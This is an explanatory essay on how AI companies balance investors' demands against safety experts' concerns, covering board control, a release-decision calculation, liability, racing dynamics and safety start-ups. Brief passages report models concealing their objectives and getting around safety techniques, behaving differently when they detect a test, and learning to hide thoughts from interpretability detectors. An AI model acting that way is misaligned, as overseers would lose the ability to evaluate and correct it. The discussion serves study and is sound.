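# How AI companies manage conflicts between investors and safety experts

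## What investors and safety experts each want from an AI company

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) depend on investors and safety experts, who judge them by different measures. Investors supply money and expect a return. Safety experts are researchers, evaluators and informed critics, inside or outside a company, who judge its work by how it affects the risks from AI. Those risks range from a chatbot's bad medical advice to human extinction, which people in the industry take seriously. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

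Investors and safety experts often want the same thing. Neither group, for example, wants a model that leaks customers' data. They disagree when a precaution costs money or causes delays. Many of the best-documented cases come from Anthropic and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says she expects the real test of such a commitment to come when the public benefit gets expensive.

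### What investors supply and receive

A company that needs more money than its customers provide can borrow it or sell shares of ownership to investors, who become stockholders. Companies that train the most capable models need a great deal of money, mostly for computing power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's prospectus, the document in which a company offering shares to the public must disclose its business and its risks. He counted $141 billion raised from investors and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

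Stockholders own the company and elect a small group, the board of directors, to manage it or oversee the people who do. The board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the chief executive. Usually each share carries one vote, so whoever buys enough shares can choose the directors. A company can also separate voting power from investment by creating several classes of shares, as Anthropic has done.

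Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, ask for more than a vote. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that these firms usually get one or more board seats, a veto over certain major decisions, and preferred shares, which typically entitle them to payment ahead of ordinary "common" stockholders if someone buys the company. The directors they appoint also see the information the board receives, and a standard contract, the Investors' Rights Agreement, usually gives larger investors regular financial statements.

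How much control an investor gets depends on the size of its stake. Insight Partners put $29 million into the banking-software company nCino in 2015 and received one board seat. By 2018 Insight held more than half the shares, and nCino later had to warn buyers of its public stock that Insight could sway corporate decisions. Hyde Park Venture Partners owned only about 15% of FairX, a start-up building a futures exchange, and appointed one of its three directors. When Coinbase offered to buy FairX, that director opposed the sale, but the two founders outvoted him.

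Investors can lose their privileges too. New Enterprise Associates, a large venture firm, put $36.1 million into a cloud-security start-up that then did badly. To attract new money, the start-up converted its existing preferred shares into common stock. The firm's stake fell from 32% to 14%, it lost its claim to early payment, and the new investors got 60% of the votes. Fan and Nguyen present this as a case of ordinary start-up finance, but it also bears on safety promises, because an arrangement that one set of investors accepts may not survive the company's next cash shortage.

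Whoever appoints them, directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the corporation and its stockholders. Most American start-ups incorporate in Delaware, so its law usually governs. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* defines care as informing oneself properly before deciding, and loyalty as putting the corporation's interests ahead of one's own. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that a board without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

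Directors' discretion has limits, as the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk in 2022 illustrates. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the offer was so far above the company's estimated worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. A board can usually justify spending on safety as good business, but this is harder when the amount shareholders would give up is that clear.

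### Why venture investors look for a few very large successes

A venture fund expects many of its companies to fail. In AVC's *Loss Ratios In Early Stage VC*, an investor reports that about 40% of the investments in one of his funds would end up worthless or nearly so, but he still expects it to be the best fund of his career. He also recalls that when his loss record looked better than that, he was told he was not taking enough risk.

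Suppose a fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies and wants to triple its money. Four companies fail and return nothing, and four return exactly what the fund invested. The last two must return a total of $260 million, 13 times what the fund put into them. The fund can lose at most $10 million on each company, but there is no limit to what it can gain. An investor in this position would rather see a company pursue an enormous market than settle for a safe, small one.

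By the time a company sells shares to the public, investors may already have priced in an enormous market. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated that Anthropic would need between $345 billion and $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so its revenue would have to grow to between five and seven times that rate. Investors who bought at that valuation have a reason to dislike anything that slows growth, whatever they think about the dangers of AI.

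### What safety experts supply, and why they rarely hold power

Safety experts assess technical questions that a company's accounts don't cover, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or whether it would behave differently if it could detect that nobody was watching. These questions are getting harder to answer. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company added that this might reduce its ability to measure the models' alignment (how far they pursue the aims their developers intend).

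Safety experts worry most about frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later adjustments to the model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A *large* frontier developer also has yearly revenue above $500 million.

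SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Many safety experts use the phrase for far larger harms, up to and including extinction, and this difference causes a good deal of confusion between them and investors.

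A large frontier developer in California must publish and follow a safety framework, a set of rules that links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the company must then have in place. The company writes the rules and chooses the thresholds itself, so the quality of the framework depends heavily on the people who draft it and test the models against it.

Safety experts also give a company credibility, which has commercial value. A business choosing a supplier cannot easily check whether a model is safe, and a respected researcher's presence is some evidence that it is. Safety experts help with recruitment too. Fan and Nguyen note that several researchers who joined OpenAI in its early years turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI offered, drawn by the idea of building AI that would benefit everyone. The website The State of AI, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report,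 describes a more recent recruit, Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. He thought the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead.

Safety experts' role gives them no vote in the company. Stockholders elect the directors, who choose the executives, who employ the safety researchers. Outside evaluators have even less authority. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but gives those third parties no power to block a release. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) raises the possibility that AI safety organisations could appoint some directors, as employees do in a workers' cooperative.

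The experts' control is informal, meaning it comes from supplying something the company needs. They can leave and say why. Skilled AI staff are scarce enough for this to matter, but the influence belongs to the staff as a whole, who may not favour caution. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to quit unless he returned, and within days he did. The signatories rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast.

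### The decisions in dispute

Five decisions come up again and again.

- What to research. Investors fear that a company which leaves a promising line of work alone will watch a rival profit from it, while safety experts fear work that makes models more powerful faster than anyone learns to control them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, which is close to the top of many safety experts' list of worries.
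- What to publish. Investors fear handing trade secrets to competitors; safety experts fear that a company will keep quiet about dangers, or else publish details that help someone cause harm. Under SB 53 a developer may black out parts of its safety documents to protect trade secrets, and may do the same to protect public safety.
- When to release a model. Investors fear arriving after customers have settled on a rival's product, and safety experts fear a release before testing has shown what the model can do.
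- How much to spend on safety. Investors fear paying for staff and computing that bring in no revenue, and safety experts fear getting whatever is left over. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* describes that promise as one the company could no longer keep as competition grew and the sums invested rose. Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned after disagreements with the leadership.
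- Whether to slow down. Investors fear losing a lead that the company may never regain, while safety experts fear that a race leaves no time to fix a problem once someone finds it. Once a company's shares trade publicly, its executives must also answer questions every quarter, and SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts "brutal" earnings calls if rivals pull ahead.

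### Divisions within each group, and people in both

Many investors also want caution, because they count a safety failure as a cost. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats misbehaving AI as an operational risk that grows as models gain access to real systems. Rolfes says it could hurt stockholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security costs, slower deployment, and lost trust among business customers. Investors who plan to hold shares for ten years have more reason to care about these risks than those who plan to sell within a year.

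Even so, costs to the company are narrower than dangers to the public. Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages on risks, including a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that such a long account of what investors might lose contains so little about everyone else. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI from a safety-minded position, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Rolfes would probably consider the parts that sound like a normal company to be the useful ones.

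Safety experts disagree about how large the risks are and whether to work for a frontier developer at all. The argument for staying, as presented in Interconnects, is that making a widely used system somewhat safer does more good than building a perfectly safe one that nobody uses. Staying also means accepting less influence inside the company. Safety experts disagree about slowing down, too. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that one company's caution achieves little if its competitors continue at full speed. A safety expert could take that as a reason to keep pace with competitors or to want regulation of all the companies at once.

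Some people belong to both groups, so a job title is poor evidence of where someone's interests lie. Amodei gives those odds of disaster while leading a company whose value depends on selling the technology. AI companies pay their engineers partly in shares, so a safety researcher who recommends delaying a profitable model could lose money if the company takes her advice. Other shareholders may find her advice more persuasive for that reason.

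### Small start-ups and frontier developers

The conflict is different in a small company that sells safety tools, such as software for testing other companies' models. Such a company trains no frontier model, so it cannot pose a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines the term. The California legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it added that their models might become dangerous later and might then require new legislation. The founders of a safety-tools company are often safety experts themselves and may still hold most of the board seats. Their investors mainly fear that the market for safety is too small for the company to become one of their fund's few big successes. Other safety experts fear that the company will gradually shift to whatever sells, or that its product will reassure customers without protecting them.

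A frontier developer's product could cause harm, and the company needs more money than any group of founders could supply. Its safety experts are mostly employees or outsiders, and delaying a model can cost billions of dollars. A mechanism for managing conflicts that works in a company of ten people may therefore do very little in a company of thousands.

A company encounters the mechanisms for handling these disagreements in roughly the following order. Its founders choose a business, and some businesses earn more from safety than others. They write plans and show them to investors and safety experts, and they may ask outside experts to review the safety parts. When they raise money, they choose a legal form and agree on terms with investors. A few companies then let a trust elect most of their directors, or keep a nonprofit parent in control under conditions agreed with state attorneys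 general. If a company's models become dangerous enough, it also needs rules for delaying or stopping them.

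## When profit and safety point to different decisions

Suppose a company has finished training a model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for three more months. Waiting costs money but makes a disaster less likely. Investors and safety experts could agree on every fact and still want different decisions, because a disaster can harm the public far more than it harms the company's owners.

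### A calculation for one release

Four quantities are enough to show where the disagreement begins.

- G is the profit the company gains by releasing now instead of later.
- p is the probability of disaster that the delay would remove. If a release now carries a 0.3% chance of disaster and a later one carries 0.2%, p is 0.1%.
- H is the total harm from a disaster, to everyone, in dollars.
- E is the value of the company to its stockholders.

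Stockholders have limited liability. If a company owes its victims more than it owns, they can take its assets but cannot make the stockholders pay the rest. Shares can fall to zero and no further. A disaster therefore costs stockholders the whole of H if the company can afford to pay it, and E if it can't. They come out ahead from an immediate release when

G > p × min(H, E),

where min(H, E) is the smaller of the two. Society bears all the harm. If it counts the same gain, it comes out ahead only when

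G > p × H.

Suppose G is $5 billion, a little less than Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose also that E is $1 trillion, close to the company's valuation, and H is $20 trillion. Stockholders break even when p is $5 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 0.5%. Society breaks even at 0.025%. Below 0.025% both gain from release, and above 0.5% both gain from delay. Between those values, stockholders gain from release but society gains from delay. At a p of 0.1%, for example, releasing now brings stockholders $5 billion at an expected cost (probability times loss) of $1 billion, while the expected harm to society is $20 billion.

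The conflict disappears if the disaster would do less than $1 trillion of harm and the company would have to pay for all of it. Lawyers call a person or company "judgment-proof" if it owns too little to compensate its victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law that being judgment-proof weakens the incentive to take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil writes that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to keep it from getting bigger.

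The table changes one assumption of the example at a time. The added figures are illustrative too.

| Assumption | Stockholders gain from delay if p is above | Society gains from delay if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Rivals release anyway, so the delay removes only a quarter of p | 2% | 0.1% |
| Outsiders lose $15 billion of benefits during the delay | 0.5% | 0.1% |
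| The company must carry $20 billion of insurance | 0.49% | 0.025% |
| Investors would also lose $4 trillion on their other shares | 0.1% | 0.025% |

### Rivals and outside benefits

In the row about rivals, p is the risk that a delay would remove if every company waited. A safety expert who estimated p at 0.05% would favour delay in the original example, but would have reason to favour release if competitors were going ahead anyway.

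The 2% figure for stockholders is based on the assumption that a disaster would ruin every AI company, whoever caused it. If only the company at fault had to pay, a company that waited would still avoid all of its own liability. Its stockholders' break-even point would stay at 0.5%, even though most of the danger to the public remained.

Rivals also affect G. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release to do more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate this contest for customers from each company's neglect of the harm it does to others. He simulates three companies as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75%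 chance of catastrophe. It takes 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the results are not forecasts. The breakdown of the gap in risk is more useful. The contest accounts for 65% of the gap on average, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The rest comes from each company counting only its own share of the danger. Making companies pay for more of the harm would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. When one company slows down alone in Gan's simulation, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

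Even so, fear of a shared disaster can restrain rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. If either gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is low, the only stable outcome is for both to race. When it is high, racing is unstable, but it is stable for the leader to pause until safety knowledge catches up. In between, either outcome can be stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide its progress, because it can build a long lead before its competitor responds. These results explain why companies might want agreements to slow development even if they had no concern for the public.

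Society's gain from an early release also differs from the company's. Customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for, and a model that speeds up medical research could help people who never buy it. If a delay would cost outsiders $15 billion, society's total gain from release is $20 billion, and its break-even point rises to 0.1%. If outside benefits are $95 billion, society's break-even point reaches 0.5%, the same as the stockholders', and the conflict disappears. If outside benefits are larger than that, stockholders would be the more cautious group.

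Society can also gain less from an early release than the company does. If $4 billion of the company's $5 billion is business taken from competitors, society gains only $1 billion and should prefer delay at any p above 0.005%.

### Insurance and liability

A government can make a company bear more of the harm by requiring it to buy insurance. An insurer that can see how careful a company is will charge a careful one less, which gives the company a reason to reduce the danger before anything goes wrong. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Requiring that much cover would make almost no difference to a company worth $1 trillion. For a start-up worth $1 billion that stands to gain $50 million from an early release, it would lower the chance of disaster at which stockholders break even from 5% to 0.24%.

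Trout works for an AI insurance company, but he also concludes that insurance would do little about the limited assets of the largest developers. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He thinks the race for market share distorts their decisions more than their limited assets do.

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to AI developers, so that they pay for harm however careful they were. This is already the rule for blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. At present, he argues, a developer usually pays only if victims can prove that it neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. The calculation above, in which companies pay for all harm up to E, therefore overstates what they would pay. If a disaster did $2 trillion of harm and the company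 expected to pay for only a tenth of it, its stockholders would break even at a 2.5% risk of disaster, compared with 0.25% for society.

Even under strict liability, courts can't collect more than the company has. Weil proposes that they also award punitive damages for near misses, where an AI system did a small amount of harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. These damages would be for the larger risk. This works only if near misses are common. If courts could collect $20 billion for each one, a thousand near misses per catastrophe would cover the full $20 trillion in the example, but ten would cover only $200 billion.

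Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends strict liability with a cap, as in nuclear power, partly because insurers can afford to offer cover if liability is capped. Weil replies that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes. In the calculation, a cap below E would raise the stockholders' break-even point.

### Investors who own the rest of the economy

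Much of the stock in large public companies belongs to funds that own a little of almost everything. If an AI disaster also took $4 trillion off the value of the other companies, an investor who held the same fraction of every company would lose as much as if E were $5 trillion, and would break even at 0.1%. On this reasoning, a widely diversified investor should want more caution than a founder whose fortune is in one company.

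*The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) examined the same hope for climate change and found it weak. Funds count only harm that lowers the value of their shares, which leaves out most harm to people and small businesses. They also invest disproportionately in rich countries, so harm in poorer countries affects them less. The stock market discounts the future at 7% a year or more, while experts on climate damage mostly recommend 1% to 3%. For AI, discounting matters less if the danger is only a few years away, but the uncounted harm to people matters more because deaths are a large part of what safety experts fear.

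A fund with a small stake also has little reason to act alone. According to *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), individual investors price in their exposure to a shared disaster but treat the disaster's probability as fixed. Each would rather someone else paid to reduce that probability. In some companies, a founder can outvote the other shareholders anyway. Mark Zuckerberg holds 13.6% of the shares in Meta, Facebook's owner, but a majority of the votes. *Controlling Externalities* (2021) concludes that controlling shareholders typically have weak financial reasons to reduce harm to outsiders.

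James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to turn the diversified-investor argument into a legal duty. He claimed that Meta's directors had increased its profits in ways that harmed the wider economy, and therefore their stockholders' other investments. Laster (2024), a Delaware judge, dismissed the case in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company, although a company can write a different duty into its charter.

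According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), directors may choose to consider their investors' other holdings, and diversified investors, like venture funds, often encourage a company to take more risk. Such investors might push an AI company to make bold commercial bets while opposing the few that could damage the whole market.

### Whether competition leaves only profit-maximisers

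Some critics of AI companies expect stockholders' financial interests to prevail over safety promises once those promises become expensive, whatever the founders intend. Few investors and cloud companies can supply the money and computing power that a frontier developer needs, and they can take both to a competitor. The critics argue that a company that gives up profit to protect people outside it will therefore fall behind, and eventually only companies that maximise profit will remain at the frontier.

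This argument is mostly about G. If a delay might drive away investors, it puts the company's future at risk as well as a few months' sales. If the delay had a 1% chance of destroying the company, that would add $10 billion to G and raise the stockholders' break-even point to 1.5%. Society's break-even point would barely change, because a competitor would take over the customers and most of the staff.

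Employees and suppliers can also apply this pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calls them "superstakeholders" when they hold large stakes in a company that cannot function without them. The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman in 2023 owned shares that had risen steeply in value. A share sale completed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing, promised jobs to all of these employees. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would more or less stop if Microsoft cut off its access to servers.

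Investors and suppliers also lose money by leaving. A cloud company that cuts off an AI developer it has invested in loses a customer and damages its investment. Microsoft's share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke. Investors have also financed Anthropic heavily, even though its chief executive talks openly about the risk of human extinction. Such talk costs them much less than a long delay would, so their funding is only weak evidence that they would tolerate one.

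Even if the critics are right, a profit-maximiser still has a reason to avoid disaster. In the original example, it delays whenever it believes p is above 0.5%. But competition may favour companies that underestimate p. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry full of start-ups, and an overconfident founder will release a model that a better-informed profit-maximiser would hold back.

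### Whether safety already pays

Lawsuits, lost customers and staff departures can make precautions profitable. Character.AI, a chatbot company, announced new safety features after families sued it over teenagers' suicides. Musk's company xAI restricted image generation by its Grok chatbot after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised pictures of real people. Both companies acted only after the harm, but a competitor could conclude from their experience that acting earlier would have been cheaper.

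Customers can reward safety before anyone sues. Trout gives the example of chatbots making things up, which has slowed their adoption in finance. A company that fixed this would win business, so competition gives companies a financial reason to fund the research. In the calculation, a bad reputation lowers G, and successful lawsuits raise the share of H that the company pays. Staff departures can push a company toward safety or away from it, as OpenAI's case showed.

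Commercial pressure to make models safe works best on harm that is frequent, easy to trace and felt by customers. Trout argues that it does little to prevent rare catastrophes that harm third parties. Customers can't easily check a model's safety, and they may not pay more to halve a one-in-a-thousand risk. So a company could work hard to reduce false answers while neglecting the risk that its model helps someone start a pandemic, and both choices could be profitable. Companies that sell safety tools are an exception, because they make money from the precautions themselves.

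### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody can measure p accurately enough for this example. The zone of conflict runs from 0.025% to 0.5%, and two competent experts could easily disagree by more than that. Suppose an evaluator thinks p has a 90% chance of being 0.01% and a 10% chance of being 1%. The average is about 0.11%, which is inside the zone, although neither possible value is. The calculation also leaves out a reason to delay, which is that more testing might show which value is correct.

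A delay may not reduce the risk. In Gan's analysis, slowing down helps because safety research continues in the meantime. If the danger comes only from such models existing, and is the same at every level of capability, slower development only lengthens the dangerous period, so investors can reasonably ask what the company will do with the three months.

People also disagree about H, but most of that disagreement doesn't affect the stockholders' break-even point. If H were $2,000 trillion instead of $20 trillion, society's break-even point would fall to 0.00025%, while the stockholders' would stay at 0.5%. A disaster that did $1 billion of damage, the level at which property damage counts as catastrophic under SB 53, would do less damage than G. By this arithmetic, preventing it would not justify the delay even if it were certain to happen. Most people would reject that conclusion if the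 disaster also killed people.

Putting a dollar figure on H implies that money can make up for harm. But the people who gain from an early release are often not the people it endangers, and the dead cannot be compensated. Weil says that nobody would be left to sue over human extinction.

Limited liability protects stockholders' other property, but they would die in such a disaster too. An investor who takes extinction seriously has the same reason to want a delay as anyone else. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales of why investors may not act on such concerns. A small stockholder's vote almost never decides anything, so she doesn't feel responsible for the result, and she may accept a good price from a buyer whose plans she dislikes.

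## Choosing a business in which safety earns money

Founders can try to avoid this conflict by choosing a product that sells better the more it helps with safety. The choice is easiest at the start, before the company has customers to lose or investors to consult.

### How Encultured AI compared six markets

Encultured AI, a for-profit start-up with a public benefit mission, left an unusually full record of how it made this choice. In August 2022 its founders, Andrew Critch and Nick Hay, published their plans in three stages over ten days, on forums that safety researchers read. They first described a platform on which researchers inside and outside the company could run safety experiments with users of its consumer products, with the users' knowledge. The company particularly wanted to test whether an AI system could look after living creatures, which have soft bodies, personal boundaries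 and cultures. It also expected the research to help sales, because people value products that are truthful, reliable and sensitive to what they want.

The experiments needed a lot of people. The founders first thought of paying them, then decided to offer a service that people would want anyway. In the second stage, Encultured AI compared six markets by asking four questions:

- Could the company "grow safely", meaning that it could follow market incentives and still end up with something that matched its goals?
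- Would the market be a good source of training data?
- Would progress in it leave rival countries fairly calm?
- Would it allow tests of AI that gives people physical assistance?

Agriculture did well on the last two questions, since powerful countries don't feel threatened when another country's farming improves. But the founders saw no good way to involve many people in it, and they rated safe growth as no more than possible. They rated social media and therapy the same for growth. Social media had plenty of data, but it did not seem especially calming and could not easily represent physical bodies. Therapy was no use for testing physical assistance either, privacy rules made its data hard to get, and its effect on relations between countries was unclear.

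Education had good data, but it too offered no way to test physical assistance, and one country might see another's progress in it as a propaganda tool. It was also the only market where the founders thought safe growth would be "harder", because parents and governments, rather than students, usually pay for it.

Healthcare did well on every question except data, again because of privacy rules. Video games did well on all four questions, although physical assistance would have to be simulated and the effect on rival countries would depend on the game. Players pay for what they find fun, so the founders expected sales to track how good a game was for players. A commenter disagreed, arguing that game companies profit from making games as addictive as they can without provoking a backlash. If so, sales could rise while players became worse off, and games would not deserve their high mark for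 safe growth.

### The video game and the move to healthcare

A week later, Encultured AI announced that it would build a game. Experimental AI systems would enter a game world with many human players, and if a system spoiled the game for them, that would be a reason not to let it act on its own in the real world. The company needed many happy players for both its experiments and its revenue, so it expected the market to push it towards its long-term goals.

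It also made promises that might not help sales. It would keep the game open to experiments however the product developed, make sure that nothing in the game could consciously suffer, and allow violence only if the game also rewarded avoiding it. One commenter asked how such a game would compete if its makers had goals other than giving players what they want. Someone replied that safety testing might contribute to what players want. That is plausible for an AI companion that learns to be helpful, but less so for a system placed in the game so that researchers can test whether it is dangerous. The experiments that most interest safety experts might also be the most likely to drive players away.

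Commenters also doubted that the tests would predict behaviour outside the game. One warned that an AI system that realised it was being tested could behave well in the game and badly elsewhere, and that ordinary players would not try to hide the test from it. This commenter thought a few experts working under tight controls might do better but would struggle to produce enough data. Another wanted the public to meet only models that had already passed careful checks, with new models confined to high-security settings. Either precaution would separate the most important safety work from the paying customers, and the plan depended on combining them.

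Others thought the founders had underestimated how hard it is to design a game. One reader put the chance that the founders would give up within a year at about 80%, partly because the company was not advertising for a game designer. The reader then admitted overlooking a game developer on the team page, but remained pessimistic. The reader suggested that the company instead build AI for existing studios in return for permission to run experiments in their games, leaving game design to people who already knew how to do it.

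Encultured now does business as HealthcareAgents, according to Foresight Institute's *People / Andrew Critch*. Patients hire it to gather their medical records, research a health question and help them prepare for appointments. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch says that healthcare gives people more years of good health and raises the practical question of how AI can look after people while respecting their autonomy. He also fears that an economy run by machines would gradually stop serving humans, so he wants strong industries with a commercial interest in keeping humans alive and well. By then he had become warier of entertainment, which he grouped with education as a field where one country's progress might look like propaganda to another.

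Critch describes a path from game theory to video games to healthcare, but he does not say why the company gave up the game. Two years after the announcement, a reader asked for a post-mortem. Without one, it is unclear whether the safety plan failed in the market or the founders found something they thought more useful. The case still shows that a company's choice of business does little to constrain what it does later. Researchers who supported Encultured in 2022 because of its testing platform had no assurance that it would still be building one in 2024.

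### Companies that sell safety

Other founders sell safety directly. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, operated under a charity before becoming a public benefit corporation. A member of its staff explained the reasoning in a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can carry out safety research projects that would take a human expert at least six months.

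The essay names several companies already in this business. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Gray Swan attacks models to find their weaknesses, Irregular works on AI and computer security, and the AI Underwriting Company writes safety standards and sells insurance. Apollo itself now makes software that monitors AI agents as they write code.

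The case for such companies depends on what the essay calls transfer, meaning that work on customers' problems also helps with the problems that concern safety experts. A good system for stopping a business's AI agents from leaking its secrets or deleting its database may need only modest changes to catch a future model that is secretly working against its developer. Ordinary customers also supply far more failures to learn from than a laboratory could. The essay also assumes that dangerous future systems will resemble today's. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI, or who thinks safety depends on a theoretical breakthrough, has little reason to accept the argument.

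Investors also need a large market. Security makes up about 5% to 10% of the information technology market, and *The case for AGI safety products* suggests that safety could take a similar share of AI. That share of Anthropic's revenue alone, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, would be $3.4 billion to $6.7 billion a year, enough to interest a venture fund. The share could be much smaller if making AI safe proves easy. Raising money from investors would also quickly fund research that needs a lot of computing power. According to the essay, an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027.

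Even on this view, much safety work should stay out of the market. Theoretical research and most AI governance work have no obvious product, and some useful research could support a small consultancy but not the growth venture investors want. The essay recommends funding researchers for about six months so they can find out which kind of work they have before choosing between a company and a nonprofit.

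### Drift towards what sells

The same essay warns founders about "getting pulled sideways". A company might start by selling safety tests to AI developers, who then ask for tests of how capable their models are, or for training environments that make them more capable. That work pays better, so the company does more of it. Or the company might find too few frontier developers to support it and turn to ordinary businesses, whose problems may have little to do with catastrophe. Founders can give a respectable defence of each step, for example that the extra income will pay for safety research later. The essay's author personally worries about such reasoning because it is sometimes correct.

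Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio and wants many more safety start-ups, concedes that they may end up working on whatever appeals to investors. He expects growing pressure to pretend to solve problems, though he thinks nonprofits and governments face it too. He suggests a fund through which all safety start-ups would share some of the value each creates. A founder with a stake in the others would lose less by admitting that her own product didn't improve safety. Public benefit status and limits on investors' returns are other possible protections.

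Even a product that stays the same can do less for safety than its makers hoped. One commenter on the Apollo essay was considering building safety monitors but worried that they would mainly make AI more reliable for business use. The commenter proposed asking whether an AI company that cared about safety only as far as it was profitable would have built the same thing. The essay's author replied that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more useful but were unlikely to advance the most capable models, since hundreds of people at the frontier developers already work on that full-time. The commenter was not fully satisfied, because better monitors would still make developing new models more profitable.

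Another commenter thought founders should worry less about drift. Successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, the commenter argued, so a safety founder should build whatever customers want and return to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. This may be good advice for building a company, but by then the investors will have paid for a business that does something else. To return to safety, the founder will need their support or enough votes to do without it.

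Some critics say that safety companies almost always end up making things worse. Defenders reply that there are too few documented cases to call this a pattern. The strongest example they accept is Anthropic, which began as a safety company and now helps advance frontier AI, though it has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defenders add that nonprofits also drift, towards whatever pleases their funders, and can spend years on useless research without anyone noticing. The small number of failures is weak evidence either way, because most safety companies are young and the temptation to drift should grow as they gain customers and their valuations rise.

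### The dispute over Goodfire

Goodfire's critics raised a more technical worry, that a safety company might damage the tool it sells. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation and describes safety as fundamental to its mission. *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with two of Goodfire's leaders, reported that the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in early 2026, less than two years after its founding.

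The argument began with *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), in which Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns during training. For example, a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each change to the model into parts, identify what each part does, and keep the improvement in mathematics without the pirate talk.

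Critics on a safety research forum objected that this could ruin interpretability as a way to check models. If training punishes a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form that the detector misses. One participant wondered whether choosing among the parts of each change avoided this problem. Another answered that it would only if Goodfire could interpret every part correctly, and that otherwise the unwanted behaviour would move into the parts nobody understood. One critic still thought that some other way of using interpretability in training might be very helpful for safety.

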